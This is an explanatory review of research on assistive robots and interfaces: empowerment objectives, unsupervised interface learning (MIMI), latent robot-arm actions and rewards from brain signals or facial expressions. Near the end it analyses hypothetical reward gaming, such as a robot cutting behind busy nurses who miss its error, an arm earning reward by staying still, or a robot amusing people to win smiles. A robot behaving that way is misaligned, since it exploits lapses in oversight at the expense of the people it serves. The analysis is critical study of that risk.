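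Effective empowerment is a partial answer, because it gives no credit for options that people never use. It does not remove the incentive, though. Once a woman has settled into an armchair for the evening, her actions have little effect on where she will be, and a robot could earn more by keeping her on her feet. Myers and colleagues list conflict with a person's goal as perhaps the main risk of their approach. (They also assume that there is only one person to help, while *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is concerned with those who lose control as a result.)

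A more thorough reply is to count goals instead of states. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by their ability to achieve a wide range of goals that people might have. The robot doesn't need to know which of these the person actually has. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how far this can differ from empowerment. Their example has a person with four possible goals, three time steps and a robot that chooses between two set-ups:

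- **Seven switches that do nothing useful.** At each step the person can flip one of them or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. The person can't achieve any of the four goals.
- **Access to the goals.** The person can achieve any one of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the useless switches. Effective empowerment does better here because someone trying to achieve the goals won't use the switches, so their actions have no effect in the first set-up and up to 2 bits of effect in the second. The researchers state that the language model Claude drafted the paper and did its derivations, but this example is easy to check by hand.

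But effective empowerment fails if the robot swaps the results of the person's actions. In another of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has a 90% chance of achieving whichever of two goals they pursue. If the robot swaps the results, the person always gets the wrong one or nothing, but their behaviour and the outcome still share 0.9 bits of information. A measure of whether people achieve their goals, however, drops to zero. In practice, a person would probably notice the swap and adapt, but the example matters for robots that have to learn what a user's commands mean.

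Counting goals requires a designer to list the possible goals and the robot to model how the person would pursue each one, which brings back much of what makes goal inference difficult. Counting goals also doesn't seem to settle the commitment objection, because a person who could achieve any of four goals has more power by this measure than one who has achieved one of them and given up the rest.

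In all these cases, the robot doesn't know that the person wants to commit. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a robot protects people's options while their goal is unclear and helps with the goal once it is clear. This seems sensible, since in their grid world goal inference did best when the list of possible goals was short and correct, and empowerment did best when the list was long or wrong. The robot would still have to decide when it was sure enough to switch. If it switched too soon, it could again put a block on the spot the person was trying to reach.

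## Can a robot learn to follow a user's commands without labels or rewards?

Some people steer a robot with signals that have no fixed meaning, such as muscle activity in the forearm, the direction of their gaze or the shape of their hand. The interface that turns these signals into movements usually learns from labels, which pair each recorded signal with the movement the person intended. For example, before using a muscle-controlled device, a person follows on-screen prompts to open, close and bend their hand several times while electrodes record the muscle activity.

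Muscles differ from person to person, and the signals change when someone sweats or puts the electrodes back on, so users often have to repeat this calibration. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026) cites rejection rates of 23% to 44% for upper-limb prostheses, partly because they are difficult to control and training is a burden.

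*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) describes an interface that learns without labels or ratings from the user. It starts with no information about the task or the meaning of the user's signals. The title refers to a thought experiment about aliens who want something from us and send messages in a language nobody understands. The researchers assume that people's commands become less noisy as an interface becomes more intuitive. They based a score on this assumption and called the method the mutual information-maximising interface (MIMI).

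### What the score measures

Write $s$ for the state before a command, $x$ for the command and $s'$ for the state after it. The first part of the score is the information that passes from the user to the environment:

$$I(x;s'\mid s) = H(x\mid s) - H(x\mid s,s')$$

This is the person's effective empowerment, computed one step ahead.

A high value doesn't guarantee a good interface. If somebody scrambles the letters on a keyboard, each key still types exactly one letter, so the keys control the text as fully as before, but the keyboard is miserable to use. Reddy and colleagues therefore add the information that passes from the environment to the user:

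$$I(s;x) = H(x) - H(x\mid s)$$

This is large when the person's commands depend on the situation in a regular way. The term $H(x\mid s)$ is the noise, the uncertainty about the command once the situation is known. Low noise is not enough either. An interface could frustrate someone so badly that they gave up and always sent the same command. The noise would then be zero, but so would $H(x)$, so the interface would gain nothing from this part of the score.

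The sum of the two parts is

$$\big[H(x) - H(x\mid s)\big] + \big[H(x\mid s) - H(x\mid s,s')\big] = I\big(x;(s,s')\big)$$

which is the mutual information between a command and the change it causes.

The noise term cancels in this sum. Suppose someone uses a four-key keyboard to copy a text made of four equally common letters, and the screen always shows the next letter to type.

| What the person does | Screen to person, $I(s;x)$ | Person to screen, $I(x;s'\mid s)$ | Total |
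|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the right key on an ordinary keyboard | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Presses keys at random on a scrambled keyboard | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always presses the same key | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first row, the next letter on the screen already reveals which key the person will press, so the typed letter adds no information, while in the second row only the typed letter reveals the key. A fluent typist and someone hitting keys at random get the same total, so the score does not solve the scrambled-keyboard problem that Reddy and colleagues use to motivate the score.

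Noise lowers the total when an interface loses information. If two of the four keys type A and the other two type B, a person who presses keys at random scores 1 bit, while a person who chooses keys in a regular way scores 2. So the objective favours interfaces that let people use many different commands and preserve the differences between them. Only experiments can show whether people find such interfaces intuitive.

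### Trying one interface after another

In MIMI's online experiments, the interface was a small set of numbers that turned a command into an action. Learning went as follows:

1. The program picks the numbers at random, and the person makes ten attempts at whatever they want to do.
2. The program records each command with the states before and after it, and estimates the mutual information.
3. From all the interfaces tried so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score of untried ones and how uncertain each prediction is.
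4. The program picks a promising interface, and the person makes ten more attempts.

The last two steps are Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to problems where each trial takes a lot of time or other resources. Here, each trial takes up a person's time.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly, because the program doesn't know how the person chooses commands. It trains two small neural networks, $T$ and $a$, to make the following lower bound as large as possible:

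$$I \ge \mathbb{E}\left[T(x,s,s') - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[e^{T(\bar x,s,s')}\big]}{e^{a(s,s')}} - a(s,s') + 1\right]$$

Here $\bar x$ is a command taken from some other moment. $T$ learns to output high values for real combinations of command and change and low values for mismatched ones, much like the matching exercise in ESR, and $a$ adjusts for how high the values tend to be in each situation. The program then computes the bound on data it held back from training. It trains the networks for only 1,000 steps so the person doesn't have to wait. The resulting estimates are rough, but the search only uses them to rank interfaces.

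### Twelve people with a rotated mouse

In the first online study, 12 people moved a cursor from the middle of a screen to a target. The interface rotated the mouse's position by some angle, then used the result to set the cursor's velocity. At 90 degrees, for example, a person who aimed at the target would see the cursor move sideways. MIMI had to learn only this angle.

Each person used five random angles in one phase, and MIMI tried up to 30 angles in the other, with ten attempts per angle in both. Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the phases to balance out the effects of practice and fatigue.

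People stayed much closer to the target with MIMI than with the random angles, and in under 30 minutes they approached the performance of a program that always moves straight to the target. The paper gives these gains as curves without a numerical effect size. Across people and angles, the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance. Participants also rated both phases from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Random angles | MIMI | Significant? |
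|---|---|---|---|
| I felt in control | 4.08 | 4.92 | No |
| The system responded as I expected | 4.17 | 4.75 | No |
| The system improved over time | 3.33 | 5.83 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| I improved over time | 5.58 | 6.08 | No |

The one significant difference tells us little, since the random angles never improved and participants noticed.

MIMI usually settled near either zero degrees, which gives an ordinary mouse, or 180 degrees, which sends the cursor in the opposite direction. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, a robot could swap the results of a person's actions without reducing mutual information, and MIMI's search did something similar with real people. The participants coped well. One wrote that at 180 degrees they imagined doing the opposite of what they normally did, and that 90 degrees was the hardest. Reversed controls are harmless for a cursor but would be dangerous in a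 wheelchair the first time its user had to swerve.

The high correlation also needs an explanation, because a rotation loses no information, so the noise term should cancel. People may have got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands have the same result, or the briefly trained networks may have picked up regular behaviour more easily than erratic behaviour. The study did not distinguish between these explanations.

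Its baseline was also weak. People had only ten attempts to get used to each random angle, while MIMI's later angles tended to be similar, so people could carry over what they had learned from one to the next. A fairer comparison would have given some people a single random angle for all 300 attempts, which they might have learned perfectly well.

### Landing a spacecraft by hand

The second study used the lunar lander game that Du and colleagues had used to test empowerment, but the player controlled the thrusters with hand gestures in front of a webcam. Each command was a set of four distances, from the thumb to each of the other fingertips. The interface converted these distances into two thruster settings using eight learned weights. The only player was the first author, Siddharth Reddy.

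At first, the random interfaces required awkward hand positions or never fired the side thrusters, and the craft kept crashing. After 200 games, Reddy could manoeuvre it, usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. An engineer would be unlikely to design the resulting control scheme. Touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and slightly curling all the fingers fired the main engine. Touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. No gesture fired the left thruster alone, but he could still descend without tilting by alternating between the two sides.

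The researchers repeated the training three times from different random starting points, but always with the same expert, who knew how the method worked. The study shows that the search can end in a usable interface. However, the researchers did not test how well he would have done after 200 games with a fixed set of gestures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search.

*LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) tested a related objective with more people, but for signals sent from an interface to a person. The interface learns which lights, sounds or vibrations to use to tell a person something, such as where they left their phone, by maximising the mutual information between that hidden fact and the person's actions. In studies with 37 people online and 11 in person, participants did better with the learned signals than with the alternatives. However, this interface has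 access to the fact that matters to the person, while MIMI has only the commands and their effects.

The limit of eight weights is also low, and Reddy and colleagues attribute it to the length of a user study and the amount of data their search needs. Hariri and colleagues used an armband with eight electrodes, and even the simplest linear map from its eight signals to a cursor's two velocities has 16 weights.

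### Learning the movements first

A robot arm with seven joints is a harder case, because a joystick has only two axes. In *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations*, Mehta, Parekh and Losey (2021) had the arm learn useful movements before anyone used the joystick. Earlier systems of this kind learned from a caregiver who guided the arm through each task, but assistive robots are partly meant to make people less dependent on caregivers.

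The arm first practises in simulation, with the reward

$$r(s) = H(s_O) - \min_o d(s_R, o)$$

Here $s_O$ is the position and orientation of all the objects, and the second term is the distance from the arm's gripper to the nearest one. Entropy is difficult to compute, so the researchers replace it with the logarithm of the distance between the objects' current state and the $k$-th most similar state in the robot's recent memory. The arm gets more reward for putting objects where they have not been recently. If it closed the drawer last time, it can get more reward by opening it.

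A neural network called an autoencoder then compresses these movements. Its encoder turns each seven-joint movement into one or two numbers, called latent actions, and its decoder reconstructs the movement from those numbers and the current state. When a person controls the robot, the joystick supplies the numbers. Pushing it to the right might open a drawer, and if the drawer is somewhere else, the decoder uses the same push to send the arm there.

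The designers included the distance term because the entropy term cannot guide the arm until it touches something. Before contact, the objects stay where they are, so every movement gets the same entropy reward. Adding this guidance by hand is the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues found in rewards for self-driving cars. The designers also fixed the relative weight of the terms. With natural logarithms and distances in metres, putting a cup four times as far from its recent positions adds 1.39 to the reward, as much as bringing the gripper 1.39 m closer. The designers did not specify a task in the reward, but they did build in their belief that people use robot arms to move things.

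Mehta and colleagues compared the latent actions learned without supervision with ones learned from seven people's demonstrations. A program chose the best possible joystick input at every step, so the test measured each mapping's best possible performance. In four tasks, such as opening a drawer and pushing a ball, the unsupervised version got closer to the goal than the version learned from people who guided the arm by hand. The version learned from joystick demonstrations did better still, but it lost this advantage when the researchers added noise to the demonstrations. In a fifth task, the unsupervised arm learned to reach only two of three cups, but it learned to reach all three when its training started with human demonstrations.

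Ten people without disabilities then used the real arm to clear clutter, pull a bowl towards them, pour from a container into it and throw the container away. For comparison, they also controlled the gripper directly, with a button to switch between moving and turning it. With the learned movements they finished sooner and changed direction less often ($p < 0.01$ for both). (The reported statistics seem to count each person's two trials as independent, which somewhat overstates the evidence.)

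Users' opinions were inconclusive. They rated the learned movements as slightly more intuitive, but not significantly so, and their ratings for ease and overall preference leaned towards direct control. The arm had learned to push objects off the table because the reward is higher when their state changes more. Mehta and colleagues believe that such surprises confused people. They propose teaching the robot what people do with particular objects, for instance that it should never knock over a glass vase. Krakovna and colleagues, whose work also includes a vase to protect, penalize side effects, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding large changes.

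*LAMS* (2025) cites this confusion as a reason to have a language model switch the joystick between control modes instead. The system starts without demonstrations of the task but learns from the user by adding examples as they work together.

### Do intuitive interfaces make people less noisy?

Mehta and colleagues' study casts some doubt on MIMI's main assumption. Participants used the joystick more steadily with the learned movements, which under that assumption should mean they found these movements more intuitive, but their ratings don't clearly show this. One push of the joystick completed more of the task, so participants may have had less reason to change direction.

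Practice also makes people steadier with any interface. In *Learning to operate a high-dimensional hand via a low-dimensional controller*, people controlled the fingers of a virtual hand either with a mouse or by contracting the muscles that move the wrist. The researchers expected the mouse to be much quicker to learn, but by the end of training the two did not differ significantly on one of the main measures. In MIMI's cursor study, people also improved over the ten attempts at each angle. The Gaussian process does not include when the person tried each interface, so if practice raises the score, the improvement is attributed to the later interfaces.

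Some noise comes from the body. *De novo sensorimotor learning through reuse of movement components*, whose participants still hit only about 15% of the target points after five sessions, reports that strong muscle contractions produce more variable signals than weak ones. An interface that needs only gentle contractions could therefore seem more intuitive than it is. Fatigue also changes the signal, enough for *FatigueFormer* (2026) to classify three levels of fatigue from it. A good interface tested late in a long session may score poorly because the person's arm is tired.

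People also add noise to the data when they deliberately experiment with an interface. One participant in the cursor study twirled the mouse to find the right heading, and several used their first attempts with each angle to work out the rotation. This is a sensible way to learn an interface, but it looks like confusion in the data. Another participant lost focus after an easy angle and then struggled with harder ones, so a good interface can make the next one look worse.

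Separating these causes is difficult when the person and the interface both keep changing. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues studied people who used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a target while the decoder, the program that interprets the signals, adapted to them. The researchers model this as a cooperative game. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) reports that the model let them predict how changes to the algorithm would affect performance. But *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) proves that the researchers' method of estimating a person's behaviour can give identical results for someone who never changes and someone who does. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes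 to the decoder and watching how the person responds. A simpler check for MIMI would be to bring back an earlier interface occasionally, because if it scored higher than it had before, the person must have changed.

*Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review, concludes that fully retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments let people develop skill much as they do with a fixed decoder. The telecommunications company Orange, in an article on the muscle experiments, also reports that a decoder that recalibrates too quickly performs worse and hinders the user's learning. MIMI replaces the interface every ten attempts, so it may be scoring people before they have had a fair chance to learn the interface.

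### Fewer labels instead of none

Recent work on muscle signals has mostly tried to use fewer labels. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Online Unsupervised Adaptation of Latent Representation for Myoelectric Control during User-Decoder Co-Adaptation*, updated a decoder without labels after the electrodes had shifted. It became about as robust as decoders updated with labels, and people moved cups with a prosthetic hand about as quickly as they had before the shift. But this decoder already had a rough mapping from signals to their meanings, whereas MIMI starts without one. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* uses knowledge of the task instead. In its game, players steer a crosshair onto planets, so the planet's position indicates which way they probably mean to go.

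Labels can also come from people other than the user. Hariri and colleagues trained six controllers on muscle recordings from 306 people and compared them with three controllers calibrated for the individual user. Sixteen new users steered a cursor to targets with each of the nine. On recorded signals, the best of the calibrated controllers identified gestures with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the best uncalibrated one. Yet the share of targets people reached did not differ significantly between the two types of controller, and every uncalibrated controller produced straighter and steadier paths than every calibrated one. Accuracy on recordings was a poor guide to how well people could use a controller, so scores computed from signals alone should be treated with caution.

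For many users, this is a more practical answer than MIMI. The designers still decided which gesture meant which direction. All 16 participants were able-bodied and aged 21 to 45, so the result may not apply to someone whose muscles work very differently. Such a person might still manage a short calibration. *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget* (2026) cites a companion study in which a single labelled repetition recovered about as much performance as the best adaptation without labels. In Hariri and colleagues' procedure, a repetition of one gesture took three seconds.

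The case for learning without labels is strongest for people who can't follow a prompt or confirm what they meant. Reddy and colleagues suggest using it in brain-controlled interfaces for people with total locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but completely paralysed. These users would also have the most trouble telling anyone that the cursor was moving in the opposite direction to the one they intended.

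## Can people's unprompted reactions serve as the reward?

People who see a machine make a mistake usually react before they say anything, and some of that reaction is measurable. One example is a brain signal called the error-related potential (ErrP). *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reports that in a quick-choice task, the signal has a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after an error and a larger positive peak between 200 and 500 milliseconds after it. The person may also frown or shake their head. Qureshi and colleagues' greeting robot predicted smiles and eye contact, while other researchers use the reaction itself as the reward.

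Turning a reaction into a reward takes four steps:

1. **Record it.** A cap of electrodes picks up brain signals, or a camera films the face.
2. **Decode it.** A program trained on labelled examples estimates whether the recording contains an ErrP, or whether the expression is a favourable one.
3. **Assign it.** The program decides which of the robot's actions the person was reacting to.
4. **Learn from it.** The decoder's output becomes the reward, and the robot updates its policy.

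### Teaching gestures to a robot arm

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used error-related potentials (ErrPs) as a robot arm's only reward. A person wearing 64 electrodes made one of three hand gestures over a motion sensor, and the arm moved left, right or forward. The robot had to learn which movement went with which gesture. The reward was 1 if the decoder found no ErrP after the movement and 0 if it found one.

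People did not have to label the arm's actions while it learned, but the decoder first needed labelled examples for calibration. Each person watched 360 pre-programmed movements, 40 of them wrong, without making any gestures. With the real arm, this calibration took about 48 minutes, and the learning session that followed took 12.

Matching each signal to a movement was also difficult, because the researchers did not know exactly when a person would notice a mistake, which varied with the person and the direction of the movement. They checked two overlapping windows of 0.7 seconds, one starting just before the movement and the other at its start, and gave a reward of 1 only if neither contained an ErrP. They also left at least a second between movements so that reactions would not overlap, a pace that would hardly be workable for a robot in a busy kitchen.

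Seven people took part in a simulated version. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on wrong and right movements, was 91%, ranging from 84% to 99% across participants. The simulated arm chose correctly in 89% of its 90 movements and made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half. In the test with the real arm, which also had seven participants, balanced accuracy was 90% and the arm chose correctly in 92% of 60 movements.

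But before each session, the researchers trained the arm on three examples of each gesture, recorded from another person, with perfect simulated feedback. Much of the 92% may come from those examples, because the arm had only three gestures to learn. The researchers also ran one person's session without this training and describe the learning as stable.

The average for the real arm also hides large individual differences. The arm made only 34 mistakes across all seven people. The decoder caught every mistake for five of them, but only three out of six for one person and four out of seven for another. (Two further people had taken part, but the researchers excluded them because of a loose sensor cable and a cap that slid backwards when its wearer moved during a break.)

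### What decoder errors do

Suppose a robot should get +1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one, and the decoder is correct with probability $p$ in both cases. The mean reward for a right action is then

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-1) = 2p - 1$$

and the mean for a wrong action is the same number with a minus sign. The last column of the table gives roughly how often the robot must try each of two actions before the expected difference between their average rewards is twice its standard error.

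| Decoder accuracy | Mean reward, right action | Mean reward, wrong action | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +0.82 | −0.82 | 1 |
| 75% | +0.50 | −0.50 | 6 |
| 60% | +0.20 | −0.20 | 48 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The right action still earns the higher average reward as long as the decoder is right more than half the time. But at 60% accuracy the robot needs about 50 times as many tries as at 91%, and a person has to watch all of them. In one experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues review, the decoders were 59% and 60% accurate. The robot arm still learned a route to a target in about nine iterations, although it only had to move along a single line of positions.

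More tries help only if the decoder's mistakes are random. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, had people watch a program play a maze game. Their decoder was slightly better at recognising when the program moved to a wrong square (77%) than when it wrongly stayed where it was (72%). But if a decoder usually missed one kind of robot error, the robot would learn that this error was fine, however long the person watched.

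False alarms also become a bigger problem as the robot improves. With the real arm, Kim and colleagues' decoder caught 87% of mistakes on average and raised a false alarm after 7% of correct movements. At those rates, 93% of the detected errors are real if the robot is wrong half the time. If it is wrong only once in 50 movements, that falls to 20%, so most of the negative feedback it receives is for correct movements.

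### Learning without a head start

The same group later studied these errors in more detail in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020). They analysed sessions in which eight people taught the arm three gestures and added a fourth partway through. The arm had a few correct examples beforehand in warm-start sessions and none in cold-start sessions.

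The arm now received 1 when the decoder found no ErrP and −0.25 when it found one. For each action, the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the reward to a bonus for uncertainty, and the arm takes the action with the highest total. If we simplify a gesture to a single number that is always 1, the total for an action that the arm has tried $n$ times, with rewards adding up to $R$, is

$$\frac{R}{n+1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

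An untried action therefore starts at 1. If the arm tries it once and the decoder finds no ErrP, the total rises to 1.21 and the arm will repeat the action. If the decoder finds an ErrP, the total falls to 0.58 and the arm will try something else. When the decoder misses a mistake, the wrong action gets 1.21 and the arm makes the same mistake again. If the decoder catches it the second time, the total drops to 0.83 and the arm moves on. If the decoder raises a false alarm on the first try, the arm abandons the right action until it has tried all the others.

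| | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong movements by the arm | 31.8% | 12.6% |
| Wrong movements that the decoder missed | 37.3% | 28.8% |
| Right movements that set off a false alarm | 13.6% | 10.5% |

An arm that picked one of four movements at random would be wrong 75% of the time, so the cold-start arm did learn from people's brain signals, though it failed to learn with one of the eight people. A few correct examples cut its mistakes by more than half, which suggests that brief ordinary teaching is very useful even when a robot can read ErrPs.

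Tiredness could explain part of the difference. Everyone did the warm-start sessions first, because the researchers worried that an arm with no preparation would frustrate people, and one participant was too tired to continue after a single cold-start session. People may also respond less strongly to mistakes when an arm makes many of them. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they expected frequent errors to have a negative effect on the ErrP, and they called for research on it. If they are right, the signal would be weakest early in training, when the robot makes the most mistakes and most needs feedback.

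In the 2020 article, missed ErrPs correlated very strongly with the arm's mistakes in cold-start sessions (0.93). Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since the decoder can only miss a mistake if the arm makes one. The share of mistakes that the decoder missed is a fairer measure, and it still correlated with the arm's mistakes in cold-start sessions (0.71), but not significantly in warm-start ones (0.21).

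The motion sensor caused another kind of error by misreading about 6% of gestures. Suppose someone gestures left, the sensor records right, and the arm happens to go left. The person is satisfied and produces no ErrP, so the arm is rewarded for responding to a right gesture by going left. It learns the wrong thing even though the decoder made no mistake. Occasionally the two kinds of error cancel out, for example if the decoder also detects an ErrP that isn't there.

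### Reading faces

A camera can record people's expressions without their having to wear anything. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid viewers in proportion to the taxi's earnings so they would care how it drove. They told the viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and didn't ask them to teach the taxi.

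Software measured head movements and facial muscle activity in each video frame. A neural network then used the frames before and after each event to estimate whether the taxi had gained 6 points, lost 1 or lost 5. It needed both because people may wince at a crash they see coming or react to it late. The network received no information about the taxi's position or actions, so it can in principle interpret reactions to a different task.

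Faces are hard to read even for people. A smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects' identities hidden and tried to rank the three object types by value. The researchers scored the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guesses and −1 for a reversed ranking. The six averaged 0.21, with individual scores from −0.18 to 0.57, and only one did significantly better than chance.

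The network also beat chance on recordings held back from its training ($p = 0.0024$), though these came from the same 17 people as the training recordings. Training had used the researchers' notes on when people smiled, frowned, nodded and so on, but the network still beat chance without these notes ($p = 0.0207$).

The researchers then tested it live with ten new people, who each watched one episode. As each person reacted, the program updated its estimate of what the three types of object were worth, and the taxi drove accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions the taxi earned more than one that drove at random, and in seven the program ended up favouring values that lead to the best driving. This is encouraging because the network had never seen these faces. But random driving is easy to beat, three types of object have only six possible rankings, and Cui and colleagues call the evaluation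 preliminary.

They also tested whether the network worked for a different task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin. It gained 2 points for a can and lost 1 for any other object. Each viewer saw seven of the arm's eight fixed movements. The researchers retrained the network on the taxi recordings to give a single score for how positive a reaction was. They averaged this score over each movement, because the arm's actions lasted longer than the taxi's. When they also averaged over viewers, the scores ranked the eight movements in an order that agreed fairly well with the true ranking ($\tau = 0.70$, $p = 0.034$).

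A decoder trained on reactions to one task can tell good from bad in another, at least for people whose faces it was trained on and who again had money at stake. Only the face-reading transferred to the new task; the arm followed its programmed paths and did not learn from the scores.

In both tasks, people sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. In a shared kitchen, a cook may frown at a recipe or a phone call just as a robot passes. Cui and colleagues say that a system for such places would have to infer whether a reaction has anything to do with the robot. ErrPs are no easier to attribute, since they also follow people's own mistakes. If the cook drops an egg, the system might wrongly attribute the resulting ErrP to the robot's behavior.

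### Adding brain signals to an ordinary reward

Other researchers use ErrPs to supplement an ordinary reward. Xu and colleagues had five people watch programs play three simple grid games, and tested whether a decoder trained on one game would work on another. Their measure was the chance that the decoder gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong move than to a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. In the maze game, a decoder trained on the maze scored 0.89, one trained on a game about catching a falling egg scored 0.81, and one trained on a game about moving a cursor to a target scored 0.69. Decoders therefore carry over between tasks to some extent, but how well they do depends on the training task.

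Watching every move a program makes while it learns takes a long time, so Xu and colleagues had people watch up to 20 recorded games before learning began. They built an extra reward from the decoded ErrPs and added it to the game's own reward for winning. They reduced the extra reward's weight during training to limit the harm from wrong labels. Learning was 2.25 times as fast as without ErrPs, and the method needed about 506 labels per person instead of 2,070. At 1.5 seconds a move, that cuts viewing time from about 52 minutes to 13.

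Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, applied a similar idea to a simulated robot arm. (They are a different group from the one that taught gestures to a real arm.) The arm had to pick up a can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a loaf of bread. A neural network estimated the probability of an ErrP, and the extra reward was

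$$r^{\text{ErrP}} = 1 - p_{\text{ErrP}}$$

The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse one covered only success and collisions. The dense one added hand-designed terms for staying close to an ideal path. The third combined the ErrP reward with rewards for events such as success and collisions. These are the results from the last third of training:

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from the ideal path |
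|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| With ErrPs | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The ErrP signal made a large difference, since the arm never succeeded in this phase with the sparse reward. The researchers call the result comparable to the dense reward's, which is somewhat overstated because the success rate was 0.39 with the ErrP signal and 0.54 with the dense reward, though both rates varied widely between runs. The signal was useful even though the decoder was mostly 70% to 90% accurate, and only slightly better than chance for some people.

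But nobody watched this arm during training; the program replayed brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. Presumably a programmed rule determined when the simulated arm had made an error and which kind of recording to replay. If so, the feedback came from the rule, and the recordings mainly added realistic noise to it. The experiment is a good test of whether a robot can learn from a noisy decoder, but it doesn't test whether people's brains respond to an arm that passes too close to a cereal box. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment with the same table of results, so it does not count as a replication.

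The method also keeps the hand-coded part of the reward and adds another weight, for the ErrP signal. Kim, Shin and Lee tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 worked best. They suggest the best weight may depend on the task and on how reliable the decoder is, in which case each new user might need a different one.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Achanccaray and colleagues searched the literature in October 2025 for studies that used error-related potentials (ErrPs) to improve collaboration between people and robots. They found only 13 articles that met their criteria, all based on laboratory experiments. Three describe the gesture task with Kim and colleagues' arm, and in five, researchers decoded the brain signals only after the session ended. Average decoding accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%.

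In most of the 13, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes at random in 20% to 35% of trials. This gives a decoder plenty of errors to work with, but few people would keep a robot that made mistakes that often. With fewer mistakes, false alarms would matter more.

The 54% figure comes from a study in which people supervised a robot choosing targets for drilling, and only two participants tested the ErrP decoder. People could also correct the robot with deliberate hand gestures, which it detected from their muscle activity. These gestures made up for the very weak involuntary signal, and the complete system still reached 97.3% correct targets.

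The case for involuntary signals is strongest when people have no time to respond deliberately. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to press a key to mark each move in a maze game as right or wrong. Even those who responded to at least half of the moves caught only 53% of the wrong ones at 1.5 seconds a move and 22% at half a second. They report that their ErrP decoder did better, but they tested it on a few laboratory volunteers, who may have paid more attention than the anonymous online workers.

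### When no reaction counts as approval

With an ErrP reward, the robot gets the maximum reward whenever the decoder detects no ErrP. This can happen because the robot is behaving well or because the person isn't looking. In two studies reviewed by Achanccaray and colleagues, ErrPs were weaker when people had to do difficult mental arithmetic while controlling a robot arm, and when participants became bored in the second half of a long task in a virtual maze.

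A robot could therefore raise its score without behaving any better. Suppose a hospital robot can save time by cutting close behind a nurse. If she notices, the robot loses reward, but if she is too busy with a patient to notice, it gets the same reward as for waiting politely. A robot that is also rewarded for speed would learn to cut behind busy people, who are probably the ones it should disturb least. Kim, Shin and Lee's signal has a related weakness. It gives a reward of up to 1 for each moment without a perceived error, so a robot arm trained on that signal alone would get nearly the full reward for staying still, much like the heavily penalised greeting robot that waited.

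Rewarding favourable expressions has the opposite problem. A robot that gets points for smiles could learn to amuse people instead of clearing the table. The robots in these experiments had little opportunity to do this. Kim and colleagues' arm had three or four movements to choose from. Its algorithm considered only the immediate reward, so it could not learn to influence a person's mood or attention to earn more reward later, as a robot that maximises its total reward over an hour could.

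Cui and colleagues' taxi offers a partial solution. The program used people's reactions as evidence about what passengers, roadblocks and parked cars were worth, and the taxi drove according to those values, not to maximise smiles. Making a viewer laugh would not help the taxi unless the program wrongly treated the laugh as approval of something the taxi had just hit. But this method requires a list of the things people might care about, which is much harder to write for a hospital than for a grid with three types of object.

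### Consent and privacy

A robot that learns from ErrPs needs people to put on an electrode cap, which at least provides an obvious moment to ask for permission. A camera records the face of everyone who walks past, including bystanders who have no interest in training the robot. Cui and colleagues warn that companies or others could use their method to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, and then infer their views on sensitive subjects or make the messages more persuasive. Recordings of someone's annoyance at a robot could also be useful to that person's employer.

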